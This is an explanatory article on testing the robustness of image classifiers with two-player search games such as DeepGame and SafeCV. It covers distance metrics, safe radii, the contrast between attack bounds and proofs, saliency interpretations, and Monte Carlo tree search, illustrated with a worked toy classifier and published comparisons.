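# Testing neural network robustness with two-player games, and using the counterexamples as saliency maps

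## What robustness tests measure and what saliency maps claim

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose weights are learned from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary pictures yet change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Robustness testing measures how large an alteration it takes to change the answer. Saliency maps, which come from separate research on explanation, score each part of the input for how much it mattered to the answer. People usually view them as heat maps over the picture.

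Between 2017 and 2020, groups at Oxford and Liverpool developed a method that connects robustness tests with saliency maps. It turns the search for a label-changing alteration into a game in which one player picks a region of the input and the other changes values inside it. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) described the first version. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) added a second form of the game and proven bounds on the error in the method's results. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), extended the approach to video. The distance to the nearest alteration that changes the label is a measure of robustness. The places where alterations succeed resemble a saliency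 map, though what such a map shows needs to be stated carefully.

### Classifiers and counterexamples

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 numbers, each usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for every class and normalises the scores into confidences that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest confidence. A confidence of 0.97 does not necessarily mean that the network is right 97 times in 100.

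A counterexample is a slightly changed input to which the network gives a different label from the original. Most of the literature calls this an "adversarial example", although no adversary need be involved. In one of Wu's cases, a network trained on German traffic signs changes its label for a sign from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" when a single pixel is changed. Her full definition also requires that a person still see the original sign in the altered picture. A search program tries thousands of pictures and can't ask a person about each one, so researchers measure the distance between the altered input and the original instead. If the two are close enough, they assume that a person would see the same thing in both. Every robustness figure depends on that assumption. A test may look for a change to any wrong class or, if it is a targeted test, to one particular wrong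 class.

A toy classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and computes one score:

s = 4a + 3b + 2c − 5.5

The label is A when s is at least 0 and B otherwise. The original input is (1,1,1), where s = 4 + 3 + 2 − 5.5 = 3.5, so the label is A. No useful network is this simple, but the simplicity lets anyone work out the right answers by hand and then see how far a search or a proof falls short of them.

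### Four ways to measure a change

Suppose someone lowers a from 1 to 0.4 and b from 1 to 0.7, and leaves c alone. The three changes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. There are four common ways to measure how far the input has moved.

| Distance | Other name | Rule | Result here |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Hamming | Count the inputs that changed | 2 |
| L1 | Manhattan | Add up the sizes of the changes | 0.9 |
| L2 | Euclidean | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | √0.45 ≈ 0.67 |
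| L∞ | Chebyshev | Take the largest single change | 0.6 |

The new score is 1.6 + 2.1 + 2 − 5.5 = 0.2, so the label is still A and this is not a counterexample.

The choice of distance depends on what sort of disturbance one is worried about. Wu suggests L0 for something that covers part of the lens, such as a speck of mud, where the number of hidden pixels matters more than how dark each one becomes. L∞ fits a change of brightness, which shifts all the pixels by about the same amount. L0 is not a true norm, because doubling every change leaves the number of changed pixels the same, and it has no slope for a gradient-based search to follow. The guarantees that Wu and colleagues prove for the game do not extend to L0, and they use it only to compare their attacks with other people's.

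### The maximum safe radius

Wu and colleagues define the maximum safe radius as the distance from an input to its nearest counterexample. Every input closer than that keeps the original label, so a larger radius means a more robust decision. Their formal definition limits the search to a distance d. If there is no counterexample within d, they record a value just above d, which means only that the radius is greater than d.

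The radius applies to one input. Wu averages it over a test set and treats the average as an empirical indication of how robust the network is, but the average guarantees nothing about the dataset as a whole.

For the toy classifier the radius has an exact formula. The points where s = 0 form a flat plane, and the shortest path from (1,1,1) to that plane runs directly against the weights 4, 3 and 2. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which introduced a fast attack of the same name, gives the L2 distance for any linear classifier as the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that length is √(4² + 3² + 2²) = √29, or about 5.39, so the L2 safe radius is 3.5/√29 = 0.65. The shortest path ends near (0.52, 0.64, 0.76). Each of these inputs is between 0 and 1, which needs checking because the formula doesn't include those limits. The point on the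 plane still has label A, and the label changes just beyond it. The DeepFool attack has the same problem with real networks, so it lengthens its final perturbation by 2 per cent to cross the boundary.

The other distances need a different divisor:

- **L∞.** All three inputs can fall together, and the score then drops by 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 for each unit of change. The radius is 3.5/9 = 0.39.
- **L1.** The cheapest plan spends the whole change on the input with the largest weight. The radius is 3.5/4 = 0.875, with a falling to 0.125.
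- **L0.** Setting a to 0 gives s = −0.5 and label B, so changing one input is enough and the distance is 1. Neither of the others can do this alone: with b at 0 the score is still 0.5, and with c at 0 it is 1.5.

So the same decision has a safe radius of 0.39, 0.65, 0.875 or 1, depending on the distance metric, and a radius quoted without its metric is close to meaningless. The radius also describes only the worst direction. For example, the point (0.4, 0.7, 1) in the table lies at an L2 distance of 0.67, slightly outside the safe radius, but keeps its label.

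### Why an attack gives an upper bound and a proof a lower one

Real networks have no such formula, and researchers close in on the radius from two sides.

An attack is a program that searches for counterexamples. Suppose one returns the point (0.12, 1, 1) for the toy classifier. Running the classifier once confirms that the score there is −0.02 and the label is B. The point lies at an L2 distance of 0.88, so the safe radius is at most 0.88. Every counterexample gives an upper bound on the safe radius, but the bound may be loose because a nearer counterexample may exist, and in this case one does.

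An attack that finds no counterexample provides even less information, because there may have been none to find or the search may have been poor. Kwiatkowska argues in the 2018 lecture *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that verification is needed because heuristic search cannot rule out counterexamples. Faster attacks have the same limitation. In the *E-Globe* (2026) tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a standard gradient attack found counterexamples in 0.002 seconds on average, but it supplied no valid upper bound for any image where it found none. Those bounds are on the score at a fixed distance, but a failed attack is just as uninformative about the distance to the nearest counterexample.

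A proof must cover every input in a region, and there are infinitely many, so they cannot be tested one by one. A verifier, a program that produces such proofs, instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the current class minus the score of its rival. In the toy classifier, the margin is s. If the lower bound over a region is positive, the region contains no counterexample. To make the calculation manageable, many verifiers replace a complicated region with a larger, simpler one, which makes the bound less precise.

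A verifier can enclose all the points within L2 distance r of (1,1,1) in a box that lets each input fall by r independently. The lowest score in the box is 3.5 − 9r, which is positive only while r is below 0.39, so the verifier proves that the safe radius is at least 0.39. This bound is correct but well below 0.65. At r = 0.5 the proof fails even though no counterexample exists within that distance, because the lowest score is at a corner of the box that lies outside the original region.

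Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, use the term "geometric loss" for the looseness that comes from enclosing an L2 ball in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for a 784-pixel image. They say that tight L2 proofs that scale to larger networks remain an open challenge. Better enclosures can reduce the looseness only to a limited extent. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) concludes from this that any method built on convex simplifications of the problem must become loose once the allowed L2 change is large enough.

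Together, the two results place the toy classifier's radius between 0.39 and 0.88. A real network leaves the same sort of gap, but its true radius is unknown.

A complete verifier can close the gap because, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. In practice, verifiers run out of time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out scoring rules that allow for this. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a counterexample bears the burden of proof, since the organisers can check the counterexample by running the network.

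*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a complete verifier to measure how close a strong attack comes to finding the nearest counterexample. The verifier checked whether any counterexample lay within a given distance, and a binary search between zero and the distance of the attack's best counterexample narrowed the range to under 0.001. The network read handwritten digits and had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, yet under L∞ the search finished in only 38 of 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's counterexamples lay at 0.042 on average and the true nearest ones at 0.038, an average improvement of about 12 per cent. The attack did well on average, but in many cases the true distance was 30 or 40 per cent smaller because the attack had stopped at a local minimum. A radius estimated by attack alone can therefore be far too large for a particular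 image.

### Three questions behind the word "important"

Attribution means assigning each part of an input a share of the importance for the network's output. A saliency map is an attribution in picture form. But "important" can mean at least three things, which lead to different results even for the toy classifier.

All three inputs contributed to the score. Compared with the input (0,0,0), where s is −5.5, a adds 4 points, b adds 3 and c adds 2.

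Changing input a alone can change the decision. Changing only b or only c cannot, despite their 5 points of contribution. Changing both can, because the score is −1.5 when both are 0.

One can also ask which inputs are enough to fix the decision, whatever values the others take. If only a is held at 1, the label becomes B when b and c fall to 0. Holding both a and b at 1 is enough, since the score then never drops below 1.5.

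A heat map of this decision would show a as the brightest spot under almost any method. A viewer might well conclude that the network answers A because of a and, wrongly, that a alone is enough to guarantee that answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes additive attribution scores from sufficient reasons, which are enough to justify a prediction, and from contrastive reasons, which are what must change to flip it. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes this contrast as one between why the classifier made this prediction and why it did not make another.

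Counterexamples bear directly on only one of these questions. A single successful alteration is enough to show that a set of inputs can change the decision. Showing that a set is enough to fix the decision requires a proof that no alteration of the other inputs can change it, and failed attacks don't provide that proof, however many there are. A counterexample search does not measure contributions to the score.

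Even when used as a robustness test, the search gives an answer that depends on the distance metric. The nearest L2 counterexample to (1,1,1) lowers a by about 0.48, b by 0.36 and c by 0.24, so a map of those changes would be graded. The L0 search can succeed by changing only a. The nearest L∞ counterexample lowers all three inputs by the same 0.39, so its map would be uniformly grey.

### Two different games

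Game theory is also used to study saliency through the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's reward fairly among its members, and this use is easy to confuse with the search game. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* how the rule applies to a network. The input variables are the players, the network's output is the reward, and an absent player's value is masked with an average one. Each variable's share is the average difference it makes when it joins the others, over all the orders in which they could join. The shares add up to the output for the full input minus the output with everything masked. In the toy classifier, masking with 0 gives shares of 4, 3 and 2, which sum to 3.5 − (−5.5) = 9; masking with 0.5 halves them all. These shares measure how much each variable contributes to the output, and calculating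 them involves no turns and no search for an attack. In the search game, the players are two decision-makers who choose where and how to alter the input, and the result is a distance. The word "cooperative" adds to the confusion, because game theorists call Shapley's setting a cooperative game, while the search game has a "cooperative" version in which both players try to find the nearest counterexample.

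## Dividing the input into features and setting up the game

Player I decides where the input may change by choosing from a list of features, which in this literature are groups of input values. A feature may match something a person would name, such as the sky or a wheel, but the game does not require this. In a colour image each pixel holds three input values (red, green and blue), so a 32 by 32 photograph has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values.

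### SIFT keypoints

Wicker and colleagues wanted features that did not depend on the network under test, so they used the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), David Lowe's computer vision algorithm for finding distinctive spots in an image without a neural network. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and compares the blurred copies to find patches that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. It then halves the image and repeats the process to find larger patches. SIFT records a keypoint wherever a pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours in successive copies. For each keypoint, Wicker and colleagues keep two coordinates, a size, and a response strength, which reflects how well the keypoint persists from one scale to the next.

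Keypoints alone would leave out many pixels, so the method centres a two-dimensional bell curve on each keypoint, with a standard deviation equal to the keypoint's size. It then combines the curves into a Gaussian mixture, which gives every pixel a probability. Each curve's weight is its keypoint's share of the total response strength, so two keypoints of strength 3 and 1 have weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A curve falls to 61 per cent of its peak at a distance of one keypoint size from its centre, and to about 1 per cent at three. It never reaches zero, so a search that draws pixels from the mixture can in principle reach any of them, but it draws mostly from those near strong keypoints.

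Wicker and colleagues print a formula that multiplies the curves together, whereas a mixture adds them. This is presumably a slip, because a product of bell curves is a single bell somewhere among the keypoints, and the weights would not affect its shape.

SIFT needs no access to the network, not even queries, although the game still has to run the network to get its labels. It produces the same features whichever network is being tested, which helps when comparing two networks on one image. The argument for searching near keypoints is that when a visual system mistakes an object for something else, the structure and composition of the image must have contributed, and SIFT is a well-understood way to locate both.

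SIFT also finds the same keypoints when an image is scaled or rotated. Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford, made counterexamples for YOLO, an object recognition network, and printed one. YOLO still misclassified the print when they photographed it from several angles and distances. They attribute this to SIFT, but they did not print a counterexample made without SIFT, so the test can't separate the effect of the features from that of the large pixel changes they used.

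The weak point of guiding the search with SIFT is the assumption that networks are fragile in the parts of an image that people notice. Wu found that for some well-trained networks, background pixels mattered more than the main object. On such a network, the search would start in the wrong place.

### Sensitivity groups and superpixels

Wu and colleagues built a program called DeepGame to play the later version of the game. For most of their published examples, they measure how strongly each pixel affects the network's output, rank the pixels by that effect, and divide the ranking into groups, which serve as the features. Because the pixels are grouped by rank, those in a group need not touch each other. This method, which they describe as "grey-box", requires the network's confidences for many altered copies of the image but not its weights. In one example, they divide a CIFAR-10 photograph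 of a ship into ten features, and the most influential ones roughly trace the ship's silhouette.

Using these features, the search can directly target the pixels that the network responds to. But the features differ between networks, even for the same image, and a saliency map built on them will partly repeat the ranking used to define them.

Superpixels are patches of similar colour. Wu and colleagues produce them with k-means clustering, which starts from a chosen number of centres, then repeatedly assigns each pixel to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. Like SIFT, this method does not use the network. The patches always cover the whole image and are easy for people to see and name, but a boundary between two colours may be irrelevant to the classification. Wu and colleagues give superpixels as an example of features the game can use, and use the other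 two kinds of feature in their experiments.

### Why the features must not overlap

DeepGame requires the features to partition the input, so that every input value belongs to exactly one feature. Any partitioning method works, and the input need not be an image. Wu also lists the output scores of a pretrained network as a kind of feature, but the game could not use them directly because they are not groups of input values.

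A partition puts every pixel in exactly one feature. If some pixels belonged to no feature, the players could never change them and might be unable to reach the nearest counterexample. The proof that the cooperative game finds the nearest counterexample among the images it can build relies on each of those images being reachable by some sequence of moves.

Overlapping features are a problem in the competitive game, because Player I has to be able to keep Player II away from a fragile pixel. In the toy classifier, with s = 4a + 3b + 2c − 5.5, lowering a alone can change the label. If the features were {a, b} and {a, c}, Player II could change a whichever feature Player I chose. Overlap would do no harm in the cooperative game, where both players have the same goal.

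The bell curves of Wicker and colleagues overlap, and strictly speaking each one extends over the whole image. For DeepGame, Wu and colleagues instead compute a partition from the keypoints. A simple way would be to assign each pixel to the keypoint whose curve is highest there.

### The rules of the game

The two players are routines in one program. They take turns as follows:

1. Player I names a feature of the current picture, which at the start is the original. The picture does not change yet.
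2. Player II picks one input value inside that feature and raises or lowers it by a fixed amount τ, the manipulation step. If the step would take the value below 0 or above 1, the value stops at the limit.
3. The program runs the network on the new picture. Play ends if the picture is a counterexample, or if it lies further than a set distance d from the original. Otherwise it is Player I's turn again.

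In the formal model of Wu and colleagues, a state where Player I moves is a picture, and a state where Player II moves is a picture plus the feature Player I has chosen. The reward is the distance between the final picture and the original. A play that ends out of range therefore has a reward greater than d, which is worse for Player II than the reward for any counterexample within range.

By combining single steps, the players can make any change that is a whole number of steps in each input dimension. They can therefore reach every image on a grid with spacing τ, but none between the grid points. The nearest counterexample may lie between those points, so the distance to the nearest one on the grid is never smaller than the true safe radius and is often larger.

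A strategy may involve chance, and then the reward is an average over the possible plays. Wu and colleagues prove that Player I can do as well without chance as with any other strategy, by always choosing the same feature for a given picture, regardless of the earlier moves.

They also argue that every play must end eventually, because the steps have a fixed size and cannot shrink. This isn't quite enough, because the written rules allow Player II to raise and lower the same pixel forever. Capping the number of moves solves the problem in practice. The examples below assume that Player II never undoes a step or wastes one against a limit.

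### Helpers, opponents and chance

Player I always selects the feature and Player II always makes the change, but their aims depend on the version.

| Version | Player I | Player II |
|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues, helper | Seeks the nearest counterexample | Seeks it too |
| Wicker and colleagues, opponent | Seeks the nearest counterexample | Makes changes that keep counterexamples away |
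| Wicker and colleagues, chance | Seeks the nearest counterexample | Draws pixels from the mixture and raises or lowers them at random |
| Wu and colleagues, cooperative | Seeks the nearest counterexample | Seeks it too |
| Wu and colleagues, competitive | Selects features that keep counterexamples away | Seeks the nearest counterexample |

In the first version the reward is 1 divided by the distance, so Player I maximises it by making the distance as small as possible. The helper and the opponent give the two ends of a range of distances, and chance falls between them. In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues make Player II a helper and use chance only for the random trial games inside the search. They also replace the small step with a move that sets all of a pixel's colour channels to the highest or lowest possible value.

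Wu and colleagues drop the chance player and move the opponent's role from Player II to Player I. This makes the competitive result more useful, because a hostile Player II can waste moves on harmless pixels until the image goes out of range, and the resulting distance reveals little about the network. A hostile Player I controls only the region, and Player II still makes the most damaging change available there. The result can then support a claim about regions, such as "changes confined to this part of the image need at least this distance".

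### A few moves with three inputs

Suppose the game starts at the input (1,1,1), where the toy classifier's score s is 3.5 and its label is A. The features are {a} and {b, c}, the step τ is 0.5, and the range d is large enough to cover every possible input. Distance is measured in L1, so each move adds 0.5 to it. Lowering a by one step reduces s by 2, lowering b reduces it by 1.5, and lowering c reduces it by 1.

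In the cooperative game, Player I names {a} and Player II lowers a to 0.5, which brings the score to 1.5 and leaves the label at A. Player I names {a} again, and Player II lowers a to 0. The score falls to −0.5, the label changes to B, and the game ends at a distance of 1. No single move could change the label, so 1 is the smallest distance on the grid that does. The true L1 radius is 0.875, and the difference is due to the coarse step.

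In the competitive game, Player I names {b, c} to keep Player II away from a. Player II lowers b, the more damaging of the two, and the score falls to 2. Player I names {b, c} again, and Player II lowers b to 0, which brings the score to 0.5. On the third turn, Player II has only c left to lower, which brings the score to −0.5 and ends the game at a distance of 1.5.

Player I could have switched to {a} at the second turn. The score would then have been exactly 0, which still gives label A, but any third step would have changed the label. Player I gains nothing by switching here, and the value of the competitive game is 1.5.

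### Two versions of feature robustness

Feature robustness is the distance Player II needs when Player I selects the features that best resist change. Wu and colleagues describe two versions of it.

The simpler version starts from each feature's safe radius, the distance to the nearest counterexample when only that feature may change. Player I commits to one feature at the start and picks the one with the largest safe radius, and feature robustness is that radius. In the toy game, the radii on the grid are 1 for {a} and 1.5 for {b, c}, so feature robustness is 1.5.

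In the recursive version Player I chooses again after every move:

FR(x) = max over features of min over x′ of [distance from x to x′ + FR(x′)]

Here x is the current picture, and x′ is any picture within range that Player II can make by changing the named feature. FR(x) is 0 once x is a counterexample. If the named feature contains no counterexample within range, its value is just above d.

Under this formula, switching features does not help Player I, because Player II can change the whole named feature by any amount in one turn. Player II can therefore move to the nearest counterexample in that feature and end the play, which limits Player I to the feature's radius. Player I can also guarantee at least that much by naming the same feature every time. The best feature to name is then the one with the largest radius, and the recursive version gives the same number as the simpler one.

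The actual game differs because Player II moves one value by one step at a time. For example, an input might have four pixels in two features, {p, q} and {r, t}, and a classifier might change its label only when both pixels of the same feature have moved a step. Each feature therefore has a radius of two steps. Player I names the first feature, and Player II moves p. Player I then switches to the second feature, and Player II moves r. Neither pair is complete after two steps, so the game ends at three.

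Wu and colleagues present a proof that the game and the recursive formula have the same value when all changes come in multiples of τ. They argue that the order of the steps does not matter because the reward depends only on the final picture. In the four-pixel case, the order does matter, because the players alternate moves and Player I can use each turn to take away the feature Player II needs next. This discrepancy has little effect on their experiments, where they bound each feature's radius separately and take the largest. Their reported figures are best read as feature robustness in the simpler sense.

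Another difference is that the formula sums the lengths of the moves, while the game measures only the distance from the original picture to the final one. In L1, the two distances are equal as long as no move undoes an earlier one. In L2, two moves of 0.5 in different inputs have a total length of 1, but the final picture is only 0.71 from the original.

In every version, feature robustness is at least as large as the maximum safe radius, because restricting Player II to certain features cannot make a counterexample easier to reach. The two are equal when the whole input is a single feature.

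Feature robustness also depends on how the input is divided into features. The toy classifier has a value of 1 with one feature {a, b, c} and 1.5 with {a} and {b, c}. With three separate features it has no finite value, because neither b nor c alone can change the label. In the simpler version, splitting features can raise the value but never lower it, because Player II has fewer options within each piece than within the original feature. Comparing the feature robustness of two networks therefore means little unless both use the same partition. The maximum safe radius doesn't depend on the partition, which affects only the order of the search.

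### Four features and three budgets

Wu and colleagues illustrate the simpler version with a picture of a cat outdoors, divided into four features. They use L0, which counts changed pixels, to keep the numbers whole. Changing the label takes at least three pixels if all the changes are in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat and five in the grass. If changes are allowed anywhere, two pixels are enough. Those two must lie in different features, since changing the label within a single feature takes at least three.

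The grass has the largest per-feature radius, 5. The implications depend on the range d that the analysis covers and on the budget, the amount of change an attacker is allowed to make.

| Range d | Budget | Feature robustness | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Up to 4 | Just above 4 | Changes confined to the grass cannot alter the label |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | Every feature contains a counterexample within the budget |
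| 10 | 4 | 5 | A counterexample exists in the grass, but this budget cannot reach it |

The first and last rows both show that the label is safe from an attacker who can change four pixels, as long as the changes are confined to the grass. With a range of 4, the analysis cannot determine whether changing more grass pixels would ever change the label. With a range of 10, it finds that changing five is enough. Wu and colleagues call the existence of counterexamples "controllable" in the last case, because restricting the changes to the right feature prevents them. If the attacker can change only one pixel, no restriction is necessary, because one is below the safe radius of two.

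Control over which features change is hypothetical in most settings. Someone testing a camera can choose to alter only the grass in an image, but mud on the lens can cover parts of several features at once.

Wu also suggests a use for the least robust feature. If the cat is the most vulnerable part of the picture and a small ink stain there does not change the label, then the same stain on any other single feature won't either. This doesn't extend to changes that span several features. In the four-feature example, each of the weakest features withstands any two-pixel change confined to it, but a two-pixel change spread over two features changes the label.

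### A tree too large to solve outright

The toy game is small enough to solve by hand. With a step of 0.5, each of its three inputs has three possible values, so there are only 27 pictures. For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, the same step gives 3⁷⁸⁴ pictures, or about 10³⁷⁴. A finer step increases the number of pictures, and at 0.25 the toy game has 125.

The game tree has a branch for every possible sequence of moves, so with n inputs and plays of up to h moves, it has on the order of nʰ nodes. Wu and colleagues estimate this at roughly 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for small images such as those in CIFAR-10, and 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A computer that checked a billion nodes a second would need more than 10⁴³ years to check every node in the smaller tree.

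Much of the tree is repetition, because 20 steps on 20 different pixels can be taken in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, all of which produce the same picture. Even without these duplicates, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,000.

Features give the search a sensible place to start, such as the strongest keypoint or the most sensitive group of pixels. They don't make the game tree smaller, because Player I choosing a feature and Player II choosing a value inside it together amount to picking one value from the entire input.

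Wu and colleagues prove that the game can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but its size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. DeepGame therefore explores only part of the tree, using random trial games to look for counterexamples and more systematic searches to establish lower bounds.

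## Searching for the nearest counterexample

Monte Carlo tree search plays many random trial games, called playouts, and gradually favours the moves that have led to good results. Wicker and colleagues used it in the first version of the search game, and Wu and colleagues use it in DeepGame to find upper bounds.

### One round of the search

The program keeps part of the game tree in memory. Each node stores the number of playouts that have passed through it, the sum of their final distances, and the best altered picture found below it. At first the tree holds only the original picture. The program then repeats four steps until it runs out of time.

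The first step is selection. Starting from the original picture, the program moves down the tree one child at a time until it reaches a node without children. It should return to moves that have led to near counterexamples, but also try moves it has neglected. Wu and colleagues give each child this weight:

weight = d / (average distance of the child's playouts) + √(2 ln N / n)

Here d is the range of the search, N is the number of playouts through the parent, and n is the number through the child. The first term is large when the child's playouts end close to the original. The second term is large when the child has had few playouts compared with its siblings.

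In the toy game, the score is s = 4a + 3b + 2c − 5.5 and the range is 3. Suppose four playouts have opened with {a} and ended at an average distance of 1.25, and two have opened with {b, c} and ended at an average distance of 1.75. The weight of {a} is then 3/1.25 + √(2 ln 6 / 4) = 3.35, and the weight of {b, c} is 3/1.75 + √(2 ln 6 / 2) = 3.05.

The usual version of the algorithm would now choose {a}, because it has the higher weight. Wu and colleagues instead draw a child at random in proportion to the weights, which gives {a} a 52 per cent chance. If the averages stayed the same, that chance would never rise above 58 per cent, however many playouts the program ran. The search is therefore closer to random sampling than you would expect from its name.

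In the next step, expansion, the program adds a child to the selected node for each legal move. If Player I is to move, there is one child per feature. If Player II is to move, there are up to two per input value in the chosen feature, one for raising the value and one for lowering it. For a CIFAR-10 photograph split into ten equal features, Player II's move adds about 600 children.

The program then runs a playout from each new child, in which both players move at random until the label changes or the picture leaves the range. It runs the network after every change, which probably explains why a single round in DeepGame typically takes minutes. In the version by Wicker and colleagues, the random moves favour pixels near strong SIFT keypoints.

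Finally, the program passes each result back up the tree. Every node on the path adds the distance to its total and 1 to its count. In the cooperative game, each node also keeps the nearest counterexample found below it.

The program by Wicker and colleagues also commits to moves as it searches. After a set time, it takes the move with the best average reward and makes the resulting picture the new root. This gets it deep into the tree quickly, but it can't undo a poor early move.

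### When to stop

If the program expanded the whole tree, it would find the best result on the grid. This is infeasible for real images, so both groups either set a time limit or stop after a set number of rounds without improvement, a rule they call 1/ε-convergence. With ε = 0.1, the program stops after 10 rounds without finding a nearer counterexample, and with ε = 0.05, it stops after 20.

A search that has stopped improving may have found the nearest counterexample, or it may be stuck. Wicker and colleagues show "clear convergence" on VGG16, a large network for ImageNet photographs, but in one of their examples it takes 113 manipulations before the network classifies a great white shark as another species of shark. Another example needs 287 pixel changes. A flat curve over some 20 simulations does not rule out a counterexample that changes only a few pixels.

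On small problems, the search can find a counterexample and establish that none is nearer. For many traffic-light images, Wicker and colleagues found a single-pixel counterexample within eight simulations, in about 0.3 seconds. A counterexample must change at least one pixel, so this result is optimal when distance is measured by the number of pixels changed.

### Why the bound holds in the cooperative game

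The value of the cooperative game is the distance to the nearest counterexample on the grid. Any counterexample found in a playout is at least that far away, however the moves were chosen, so its distance is an upper bound on both the value and the maximum safe radius. The bound never gets worse, because the program replaces its best counterexample only when it finds a nearer one.

Bad moves often leave unnecessary changes in the picture, and these are easy to remove. Suppose a playout lowers c once and then a twice, ending at (0, 1, 0.5) with a score of −1.5 and an L1 distance of 1.5. Restoring c to 1 raises the score to −0.5, which still gives label B, and reduces the bound to 1. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) includes a clean-up of this kind in its attack.

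### Why it can fail in the competitive game

The proof that the search gives an upper bound does not apply to the competitive game, although Wu and colleagues state that the bound holds there too and describe the proof as similar. The value of this game is the distance that Player I can force by choosing features well. A random playout may end too far away because Player II moved badly, or too close because Player I did.

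The problem appears in a small example with two features of two pixels each. The label changes after three steps inside one feature, or as soon as both features contain a change. Player I should name the same feature every time. Player II then needs three steps, so the value of the game is 3.

In a random playout, Player I has an even chance of switching features on the second turn, which lets Player II finish in two steps. When the program first expands the tree, it runs one playout for each opening feature and keeps the larger result. With probability 1/4, Player I switches in both playouts and the program reports 2, which is below the true value and so is not an upper bound. As the tree grows, the program starts to compare Player I's options on the second turn, and the estimate rises to 3.

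Wu and colleagues print the same selection formula for both players, and it favours moves with short average distances. In the competitive game, it therefore biases Player I towards the fragile features that Player I should avoid.

The bound still holds if Player I commits to one feature at the start. Player II then makes all the remaining choices, so each run is a cooperative search within one feature. The distance to any counterexample it finds is an upper bound on that feature's safe radius, and the largest of these bounds across all features is an upper bound on feature robustness in its simpler sense. In the picture of the cat, the grass has the largest true radius, 5. If the searches returned 5 for the grass, 6 for the trees and less for the other two features, the overall bound would be 6. This is a valid upper bound, but it would wrongly suggest that the trees are the most robust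 feature.

Wu and colleagues ran their experiments this way, so the flaw in the general claim does not undermine their published bounds. For the ship photograph with its ten features, the overall bound fell from an L2 distance of 2.38 to 1.94 and then 1.75 over three rounds. Feature 4 had the largest bound after the first round, feature 8 after the second and feature 9 after the third. The overall bound is valid at each stage, but which feature ranks as most robust means little while the bounds are still changing.

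The method also needs a counterexample in every feature. For a 70 km/h speed-limit sign, the search found none in at least one feature, and Wu and colleagues count this as a win for Player I. Unless the search covered every grid picture in that feature, this result shows only that the attack failed.

### A faster search with fewer guarantees

DeepGame can also search with A*, a method used in route planning. A* keeps a list of the pictures it has reached but not yet explored. It scores each by its distance from the original plus an estimate of the remaining distance to a counterexample, then explores the one with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A* can prove lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterexample, which the next section covers.

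To find counterexamples faster, Wu and colleagues multiply the estimate of the remaining distance by a constant. In the toy classifier, an L1 change of 1 can lower the score s by at most 4, so s/4 never overestimates the remaining distance. The picture (1, 1, 0.5) has distance 0.5 and score 2.5, for a total of 1.125. The picture (1, 0.5, 0.5) has distance 1 and score 1, for a total of 1.25. Ordinary A* explores (1, 1, 0.5) first because its total is lower. Multiplying the estimates by 10 changes the totals to 6.75 and 3.5, so the search explores (1, 0.5, 0.5) first.

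The inflated search thus follows whichever path has lowered the score most, and the distance already covered has little effect on the choice. The first counterexample it reaches is no longer guaranteed to be the nearest on the grid, and the search cannot prove a lower bound. The counterexample is still real, and its distance from the original input is a valid upper bound.

### The comparisons of 2017 and 2018

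Wicker and colleagues tested their program, SafeCV, on 1,000 random images from each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They allowed it one minute per image and measured distance in L0. The average distance on MNIST was 14.1. They compared this with 8.5 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which treats the search as an optimisation problem, and 17 and 20 for two variants of JSMA, which uses gradients to pick the most influential pixels one after another. Both attacks need access to the inside of the network, so beating JSMA was a respectable result for a black-box method.

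However, Wicker and colleagues did not run either rival attack. They copied the figures from Carlini and Wagner's paper, which used different networks and images. The units also differ on CIFAR-10. SafeCV changed an average of 9 input values, while the Carlini-Wagner attack changed an average of 5.8 pixels. Each pixel has three input values, so the Carlini-Wagner average is between 5.8 and 17.4 input values, and the comparison can't show which attack did better.

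Wu and colleagues held much of this constant in their comparison. They ran six tools on the same networks, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, and counted only images that the network classified correctly. Each tool had up to ten minutes per image, and all distances are in pixels.

| Tool | MNIST, mean pixels | MNIST, mean seconds | CIFAR-10, mean pixels | CIFAR-10, mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
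| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
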